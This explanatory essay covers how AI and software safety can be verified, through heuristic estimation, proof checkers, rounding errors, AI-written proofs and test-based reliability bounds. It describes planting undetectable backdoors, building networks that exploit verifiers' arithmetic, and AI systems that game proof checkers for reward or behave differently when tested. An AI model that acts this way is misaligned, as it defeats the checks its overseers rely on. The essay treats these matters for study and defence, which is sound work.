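Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to consider what is typical of errors instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, is developing this idea. Its heuristic estimates treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. For the hundred random errors, such an estimate gives a typical total of about 10, but the real total could be higher, so the estimate is not a bound.

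The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one prompt in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ prompts, but estimating the three rates separately takes only about 3 million.

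Now suppose that one prompt in 10 million contains a phrase that makes all three conditions true. Each condition still holds for one prompt in a million overall, so the three rates are unchanged. But the true chance of a catastrophe is now at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate. For a system that answers a billion prompts a day, the difference is enormous:

| Method | Chance per prompt | Catastrophes |
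|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 10⁻¹⁸ | One in about 2.7 million years |
| Assume nothing | At most 10⁻⁶ | At most 1,000 a day |
| Know about the phrase | About 10⁻⁷ | About 100 a day |

The bound of 10⁻⁶ is sound because the three conditions can't all hold together more often than any one of them holds. It requires no understanding of the system, but it is ten times too high. The data used for the estimate would probably not reveal the mistake, because there is a 74% chance that the phrase appears in none of the 3 million prompts.

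The Center responds that such a correlation must have a cause in the network's structure. Once an explanation includes the fact that all three conditions respond to the same phrase, the estimator can use this and get about 10⁻⁷. A tight estimate would require an explanation that an algorithm can use, but no person would have to understand the explanation or the network. The explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself.

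The Center has turned this into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's outputs over N random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The Center conjectures that, for any network design, some "mechanistic" estimator can do at least as well in about the same time if it is given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's own weights. The error is averaged over random questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

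"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but roughly it means that the estimator never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless it had an explanation of why the output was always 1. Avoiding the assumption helps if a network behaves well on every test but badly elsewhere, but when the tests are representative, it makes the estimate far worse until someone finds the explanation.

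### Estimating very rare outputs

Nobody can measure a probability much smaller than 1/N from N samples. A million trials will almost certainly miss both an output with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but the first will probably appear once a system has answered tens of billions of prompts.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared ways of estimating how often a small transformer chooses a particular rare token. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The other, which is closer to the Center's programme, fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and extends it to cases too rare to observe. Both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better.

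*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If, for example, one input in ten brings the target token past a first score, one in ten of those brings it past a higher score, and so on, the probability after nine levels is 10⁻⁹. A few thousand inputs per level may be enough to estimate it. The method requires scores from the model but no explanation of how the model works. It also depends on the scores rising gradually. If only an exact password triggers the output, inputs that are nearly right may score no higher than any others, in which case the scores can't guide the search.

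### Reading the weights against sampling

The Center's researchers then turned to simpler networks with random weights, as one of them, Jacob Hilton, explained in the talk *Low probability estimation*. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents the main result so far, a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) without running it. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

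For the first layer, one formula gives the average output of a ReLU. Suppose the inputs x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a ReLU receives z = 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2. Then z is also normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the average of max(0, z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

In later layers, the quantities are no longer independent or exactly normal. The algorithm tracks statistics called cumulants, which describe the quantities' averages, how pairs of them vary together and, at higher settings, how larger groups do. If it tracks cumulants for groups of up to K quantities, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the number of units per layer, n, grows.

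Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best algorithm requires less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers units whose outputs are polynomials, but experiments with ReLUs gave similar results. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the highest setting tested, K = 4.

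The advantage was greater for rare events. For networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output unit exceeded 3. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, their typical error was below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Sampling with the same computation would nearly always have found no cases.

The estimates' error is small on average over networks with random weights, which does not guarantee a good estimate for any one network, let alone one designed to mislead the estimator. The algorithms needed fewer operations than sampling but often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimised the code. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the next step is to update the estimate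 as training changes them.

That step is much harder, because training can create the kind of complicated correlations that the algorithm leaves out. The Alignment Research Center has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights. But a staff member writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

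The Center also tested its approach publicly in the summer of 2026, in a contest it held with the company AIcrowd. Entrants estimated the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 units, using any method within a limit that allowed about 65,000 runs of each network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *predicting a network without running*, by the entrant jamesrahenry, describes how these methods improved on random sampling. Some spread the test inputs as evenly as possible over all directions. Others used the weights to find units that were almost always on or off, and used their computation on the rest, so even the sampling methods drew on some knowledge of the network.

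According to the same account, one team calculated that a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to make methods like the Center's more competitive. A network's depth therefore greatly affects whether analysing its weights works better than running it, and many trained networks are deep.

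Some tight bounds require little or no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues found the exact accuracy by trying every list, and a proof that used very little of their explanation gave a bound of 95% with about four million times less computation. Understanding mattered most when they had to reduce the computation further, where it raised the bound from 35% to 70%. Sampling estimates averages well without any explanation, while analysis of the weights helped most with rare outputs in shallow networks. All these networks were small, and many had learned nothing, so the results are weak evidence about leading language models. Still, short, tight proofs about a whole trained network have so far depended on knowing a good deal about how it works.

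### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets someone who knows a secret change a network's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected in any reasonable time if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The network behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, in which case it changes its answer. Assuming nobody can efficiently forge signatures, someone who can only run the network can't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. But someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

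Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. In one version, the units compute waves, and the attacker chooses weights that follow a regular pattern along one secret direction. A small change to an input in that direction then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses the network's answer. Nobody can efficiently tell these weights from ordinary random ones without knowing the direction, provided that continuous learning with errors is a hard problem. Its assumed hardness is closely related to that of the problems behind lattice cryptography.

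This means that any efficient, sound verifier that sees only the weights and data must fail on almost all honest networks of this kind, even if they have safety margins. Suppose such a verifier could prove safety margins for 90% of them. It could never prove them for the backdoored networks, which don't have them, so anyone could detect backdoors by running the verifier and seeing how often it succeeded. The theorem rules this out.

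The theorem also applies to verifiers that rely on understanding. If people or programs could efficiently extract from the weights an explanation good enough to prove the margins, they could use it to detect the backdoor. The result therefore shows that some networks may be impossible to understand well enough to prove the margins from their weights alone. It doesn't show that understanding would solve the problem.

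The theorem leaves many other guarantees possible. Inputs that trigger the backdoor can be so rare that they hardly affect average accuracy, so a bound like the one for the four-number task could be both tight and true of a backdoored network. A slow verifier might still succeed on a small network, because the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with size. The theorem also requires the attacker to control part of the training process, but in practice attackers can often only add bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors of this kind lack cryptographic protection.

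A verifier could also use information beyond the weights. If someone trustworthy supplied the random numbers, the attacker could not plant the pattern. The Alignment Research Center accepts that analysing the finished weights could be hopeless if someone had deliberately scrambled them, so it wants to go further and record structure as training creates it. No one has yet shown how to do this for a realistic network.

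The braking guard would still stop a car whose driving network had a backdoor, unless the guard relied on another backdoored network to detect obstacles.

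## Checking what the proof assumes about software and hardware

The braking guard is a line of arithmetic that a programmer writes as code. A compiler translates the code into machine instructions, an operating system decides when they run, and a chip carries them out. If any of these steps goes wrong, the car may hit the obstacle even though the proof is correct and the brakes work. The code, compiler, operating system and chip, together with the program that checked the proof, form the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to hold for the running system.

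An auditor can go through the trusted base layer by layer:

| Layer | What could go wrong | How to rely on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof | Keep it small, or run a second checker |
| Compiler | It translates correct code wrongly | Use a verified compiler, or prove the machine code |
| Number format | Rounding pushes an output past its limit | Prove a stricter limit |
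| Operating system | Another program overwrites the guard's memory | Use a verified kernel |
| Hardware | The chip corrupts or leaks data | Test it, or compare two chips |
| Deployed version | Someone updates the network after the proof | Check that the files are identical |

### The proof checker

AI systems can write long proofs but make mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that mistakes in proofs hardly matter, because the checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof and forces the AI system to try again. ARIA relied on the same argument when it invited teams to verify security software with AI. Its call for proposals, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

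Proof checkers have bugs too. Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. These bugs usually involve an odd combination of features, so an honest user is unlikely to trigger one by accident. But an AI system that earns a reward for every accepted proof might find one. Keles notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a tool called Comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them.

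Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that the definitions in a theorem are the intended ones. The company Succinct had Claude write a formal proof for one of its cryptography papers. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a mistake in the trusted base made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, though the weaker one would have been easier. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the definitions.

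Most neural-network verifiers have no small checker. Anyone can confirm a reported counterexample by running the network, but to accept a reported proof, users have to trust the whole tool. ACT's wrong answers in the 2026 competition show that this trust can be misplaced. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended one verifier so that it also writes out a proof for a separate program to check.

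### Compilers and machine code

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this by generating random C programs, compiling each one with several compilers, and comparing the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

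CompCert was one of the compilers tested. It has a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning, but when the testing began, the proof did not cover the first stage, which reads the C code, and the researchers found wrong translations there. They also found an error in CompCert's model of the PowerPC chip. One instruction stores a signed number in 16 bits, so the number can't go below −32,768. The model left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, which the assembler rejected.

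The researchers later tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. In every other compiler, they had found bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's middle stages, which its developers had proved correct.

Another option is to prove properties of the machine code itself, so that it doesn't matter whether the compiler was right. Keles points out that this also avoids having to model every programming language separately. The proof relies instead on a model of the chip. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library that AI systems wrote entirely in assembly language, includes models of six chip families. Its proofs show that each routine computes the right function and that its running time reveals nothing about the secret key. Keles welcomes the approach but considers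 the part that must still be trusted huge, because it includes the chip's instructions and the way Linux runs a program.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most fractions inexactly, whereas proofs about neural networks usually treat the arithmetic as exact. The small network used earlier to illustrate safety margins computes y = max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2). When each input could change by up to 0.3, the proof showed that y is never below 0.4, which just met the specification. One permitted input is x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.2. With standard 64-bit numbers, a computer gets:

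- 0.8 + 0.2 = 1
- 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6000000000000001
- y = 0.3999999999999999

The program breaks the specification although the proof is correct. The error is tiny here, but it grows in the shorter number formats that AI chips use to save time and memory. Each format has a whole number so large that adding 1 no longer changes it:

| Format | Adding 1 has no effect on |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 9,007,199,254,740,992 |
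| 32-bit | 16,777,216 |
| 16-bit (standard) | 2,048 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16, common in AI) | 256 |

Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Let B be 16,777,216. In 32-bit arithmetic, (B + 1) − B is 0, because B + 1 rounds back to B, while (B − B) + 1 is 1, the right answer. Each unit in a network may add up thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor divides these additions among many small processors. The order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the graphics processor is handling.

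Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point error can invalidate certificates for real networks. They adjusted a picture's brightness until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust within a margin around it. They then searched just inside the edge of that region and found pictures that the running network misclassified. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

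The attack on ordinary networks works only where the proof has almost no slack, so by itself it's a modest problem. A dishonest supplier can do much more by designing a network to exploit differences in arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one with B could serve as the detector. If the verifier adds in the order (B − B) + 1, it always gets 1. If the deployed chip adds in the other order, it gets 0, and the network can use that 0 to switch on behaviour that the proof doesn't cover. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

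Rounding the verifier's own bounds outwards does not fix this. As Szász and colleagues prove, it only guarantees that the bounds contain the exact output, which may differ from what the deployed program computes. An engineer can instead allow for the worst rounding error in any order. For a sum of n numbers, the error is at most

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs),

where u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. With 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the allowance is about 0.06, which may be acceptable. In the standard 16-bit format, u is about 0.0005 and the allowance is nearly 490, which is useless for a sum that can't exceed 1,000. Many chips therefore multiply in 16 bits but add in 32. Even so, later layers can enlarge the errors from earlier ones, and Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the real output takes much more computation than bounding the exact one.

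For a small controller, the designer can easily fix this by proving that y is at least 0.41 when only 0.4 is needed. The designer can also use only whole numbers inside the network, since adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as none gets too large for the format. The verifier then has to check this whole-number version, because converting the weights changes the network.

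### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

A bug in verified software doesn't necessarily mean the proof was wrong. If every assumption holds and the proved property still fails, the bug is inside the proved part. If an assumption is false, the bug is at the edge of that part. Both kinds can do the same damage, but an auditor looks for them in different places.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to work together even when messages arrive late or not at all. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

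| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide an extra command inside a request |
| Specification | 3 | The specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 2 | A tool reported success although the prover had crashed |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. But the researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, which are hard to get right and which the developers had proved correct. All 16 bugs involved false assumptions, mostly where proved code met unproved code. The boundary between the two is therefore a good target for testing, and the researchers built a toolkit for this that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

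Paulson writes that people don't find bugs in verified code, while Keles writes that CompCert and seL4 did have bugs. These claims are easier to reconcile given that Paulson is writing about the code that the proof covers, and Keles is warning people who take "formally verified" to describe a whole product. Keles wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people state exactly which properties they proved and what they trusted.

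### What seL4 assumes

The developers of seL4 publish their assumptions. The original 2009 proof covered the kernel's C code but assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. A later proof connected the C code to the machine code, so on some chips users no longer have to trust the compiler.

The main proof also assumes that devices won't overwrite the kernel. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel, so the system's builder must restrict these devices or trust them. The proof also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets from how long operations take.

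An assumption of this kind failed in 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system. The chips computed the right results but left traces of the secret data, which programs could recover by timing memory accesses. The hardware model used in seL4's proof did not include these traces, so the proof was still correct, but seL4, like other operating systems, needed a workaround on the affected chips.

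A published list of assumptions lets a customer decide whether they fit its own use. A satellite builder who runs only trusted programs may not worry about Meltdown, but a company that rents one computer to several customers has to. Large neural networks usually run on a much bigger trusted base, which includes graphics processors, their drivers and libraries for fast arithmetic. No one has verified all of it.

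### Whether the verified model is the one that answers

A certificate applies only to the weights that were verified. If a company proves a margin for a network and then compresses it to 8-bit numbers, trains it further or replaces it, the proof no longer applies. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists a match between the verified and deployed systems as one of the conditions for a proof to be meaningful.

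A user who controls the computer can easily check that the system is running the weights that were verified. They calculate a short fingerprint of the weights file when the verifier runs and again when the system starts. If even one weight has changed, the two fingerprints will almost certainly differ. Someone who uses a model over the internet can't do this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service could secretly substitute a different model to save money, or an attacker could alter the response on its way to the user.

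Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, uses cryptography to prove which model produced a response. The provider first commits to a model by publishing something like a fingerprint of it. The provider can then attach to each response a short proof that this model produced it. The user can check the proof without trusting the provider or any service in between.

The main drawback of FlashProve is its overhead, which Pogorelec (2026) gives as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. With that much overhead, a provider could more easily prove a few responses for an auditor than all its responses to customers. The proof also shows only which model answered, not whether the answer is safe.

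### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs that reduced the trusted base took too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger set of proofs, covering 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a few weeks. Researchers at Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published the proofs in October 2026.

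The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. For each library, programmers had already written one or more entry points, small programs that pass any given string of bytes to the library. The researchers turned these tests into specifications as follows:

1. They compiled the entry point and the library into one program for RISC-V chips.
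2. They stated that, for every input under 64 MB, this program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and the core of the Rocq proof assistant checked it.

There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so a proof covers far more cases than any test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the researchers proved the property for 239 entry points. The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the proofs for seL4. The proof for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines.

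Some proofs failed at first because the property was false. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to take over a computer.

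The guarantee has several conditions:

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| Programs compiled for RISC-V | The x86 and ARM versions that most people run |
| Programs with a single thread | Errors that arise when several threads share memory |
| Libraries built into the program | Libraries that the system links when the program starts |
| The 239 entry points | Other ways to call the same libraries |
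| Inputs under 64 MB and a fixed memory budget | Larger inputs and other amounts of memory |
| The libraries as patched, where Claude fixed bugs | Copies that nobody has updated |

The proofs also depend on a model of the chip and of Linux. According to OpenNET, they leave out abnormal behaviour of real hardware. Anthropic is publishing many of the proofs and parts of the trusted base, and has invited others to check them. It is also publishing the specifications of programs for which it found no proof.

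The few weeks spent on the libraries and the 20 person-years spent on seL4 produced different kinds of proof. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires. The library proofs show only that the libraries never crash, which would also be true of a library that ignored its input and stopped. The seL4 team also had to develop many of its methods, while Claude could build on decades of such work. On the other hand, the seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind, while most of the 123 libraries come from programmers who never expected anyone to verify them. The comparison doesn't give an exact speed-up, but it shows that a useful kind of proof no longer needs years of expert labour for each program.

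Claude also proved stronger properties in a few cases. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. That description could be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the usual one. The two gave the same result for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences were known special cases.

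### Other AI-written proofs

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have started to fill the first gap in the table, the lack of proofs for common chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Such code is much harder to analyse. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V setting, while the glibc version that Leip's team analysed has 316, with 45 jumps between them.

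The x86 proof holds only if the processor is the model on which the team developed the proof, the operating system does not refuse the program's requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash before its main part begins, though it limits what the program may do in that case. Leip lists all this, so a user can see which conditions a particular server meets.

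Google DeepMind proved much more about one important program, the library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the library's machine code, including a proof of forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust the specifications and chip model that the proofs rest on, which total about 26,000 lines. The proofs apply to the library without any changes to make it easier to verify.

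A verified stack is a set of layers, from the application down to the chip, in which each layer's proof establishes what the layer above assumes, which leaves less to take on trust. Earlier verified stacks took expert teams years to build. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a single specialist built one with a fleet of AI agents. One person can now attempt such a project, though the author doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

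Keles observes that seL4 and CompCert earned their reputation because people reviewed them extensively and other researchers built on them. Keles guesses that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and people can't review all of it as closely.

### Why the code around a model matters

None of these new proofs concerns how a neural network behaves. The libraries and the Signal code are ordinary software, in which each instruction has a definite purpose and the specification is fairly clear. Engineers could prove that a server running a language model never crashes and always delivers each response to the right user, but the proof would still hold if the response were a convincing lie.

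The software that runs a model still affects safety. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, a project that aims to verify software for running language models. Several customers' requests often share one graphics processor, so a fault could let one customer see another's data. Another fault could let an attacker shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on. ARIA is funding the project through its call for verified security software.

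Verified code also makes guards more reliable. The proof for the agent framework PocketFlow didn't cover the operating system or the Python software underneath. If an AI agent found a bug in either, it might open files without going through the framework. Proofs about those layers would rule out whole classes of such bugs, but they would not stop an agent from persuading a person to grant it more access.

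For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about AI security in general. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. Its aim would be to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without permission.

Permission rules for AI agents came third in that ranking, and hardware that protects data and model weights during use came fourth. Formal verification was not among the six most cost-effective areas. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company whose products fit the recommendation on formal verification, and independent reviewers examined the paper with this in mind.

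In an earlier and broader survey, *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The experts judged how far each area would reduce severe harm and whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. They favoured practical work, such as testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring AI agents, over theory.

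Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. Some concern the trusted base directly, such as protecting the supply chain and keeping data safe inside the hardware. The others concern understanding a model's inner workings. The results are only a rough guide, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and some areas near the top had ratings from only three or four people. The experts answered between December 2024 and March 2025, well before AI systems wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries and Signal, so their estimates of what a given sum can buy may be out of date for work that relies on proof.

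## Combining the proof with test evidence

Unlike a proof, a test covers only the cases someone tries, but it runs on the real system, including its chip, compiler and brakes. Engineers can combine the two in a single estimate of risk if they know the assumptions behind each.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a driving network handles 10,000 test situations without a failure. If it fails each time with probability p, independently of the other trials, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 10,000 and p at 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5%. So either the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, or the testers saw something that had less than a 5% chance of happening. In general, n failure-free trials give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of

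1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Failure-free trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |
| About 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

One failure among the 10,000 trials would raise the bound to 4.7 in 10,000. Retraining the network to remove the fault doesn't restore the old bound, because the retrained network is a new one and the count of trials starts again from zero.

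The last row of the table is the one aviation needs, because its rules allow a failure that could destroy an aircraft only about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where this figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of failure to prevent. If none is to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each kind must occur less than once in a billion hours.

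Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would have to run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed once. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 114 years.

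Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. They concluded that testing can't establish such low failure rates for software that controls a machine in real time.

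Their argument is weaker for software that testers can run much faster than it runs in use. By their formula, a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, needs only 1.3 years of testing. An AI service that answers a billion prompts a day could also run three billion trials. But someone has to judge every result, and at one second per answer, three billion answers would take a person 95 years. An automatic judge is faster, but the bound doesn't cover any kind of failure that the judge never detects.

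### Changed conditions and attackers

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Suppose a car fails on 1% of trips in snow and never otherwise, and 1% of the test trips are in snow. Its failure rate in testing is 1 in 10,000, so it has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 test trips without a failure. If the company then sells the car in a region where half of all trips are in snow, the failure rate rises to 50 in 10,000, about 17 times the bound, even though the car is the same and the testers calculated correctly. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes such changes in conditions as inevitable in real applications.

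The bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to random prompts, so it may not hold against an attacker who chooses them. If one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot reveal a password, 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The bound also fails if the system can detect when it's being tested and behaves differently, because the trials are then no longer a sample of its behaviour in use.

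### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses test data to attach a guarantee to a network's individual answers. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a probability of 99%, the method could work like this:

1. Collect 999 labelled pictures that played no part in the network's training.
2. Give each picture a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the right label.
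3. Sort the scores and take the 990th lowest. Suppose it is 0.97.
4. For a new picture, include every label whose score is at most 0.97, which means every label to which the network assigns at least 3%.

If the network gives a new picture 90% for "fox squirrel", 6% for "grey squirrel" and less than 3% for each other label, the set contains both squirrel labels. The guarantee comes from ranking the new picture's score for its right label with the other 999 scores. If all the pictures come from the same source in random order, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the right label.

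This holds for any network, though a poor one produces larger sets. The method also works for measurements. If a camera system overestimated the distance to an obstacle by at most 1.5 metres in 990 of 999 trials, a guard can subtract 1.5 metres from each new reading. The true distance is then at least as large as the corrected reading with 99% probability. The proof about the guard stays the same, and the error in the guard's most doubtful input now has a statistical bound.

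But the 99% is an average over all pictures. If 9% of them are taken at night, the method could be right 99.9% of the time by day and only 90% of the time at night. With ten readings a second, the error would also exceed the 1.5-metre allowance about six times a minute on average, and because successive pictures are similar, these large errors may occur close together. If conditions change, the guarantee no longer holds, and neither does the bound from failure-free tests.

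Developers can sometimes correct for such changes while the system is in use. The National Academies note that a car can compare its predictions of where other vehicles and pedestrians will go with where they went only seconds later, so it can keep adjusting its estimates of uncertainty. They add that no general method yet exists for more complex predictions, such as the shape of a tumour.

### A complex channel and a simple one

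The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that so much software had no faults. Its makers only had to show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The other system is much simpler and uses no software. Littlewood helped assess the station's safety in the early 1990s, and his paper with Rushby grew out of that work.

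If both systems were complex, it would be wrong to multiply their failure rates. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each system fails on 10% of the difficult ones and never on the others. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands, so multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But even if their failures on difficult demands are independent, both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000.

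Littlewood and Rushby found that multiplication is valid if the simple channel might be perfect, in the sense that it would never fail however long it was used. Let pA be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and pB the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. The proof is short:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the whole system never fails, because either channel can make it safe.
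2. If the simple channel is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once pA and pB are known, that fact gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on a particular demand.
4. The chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most pA × pB.

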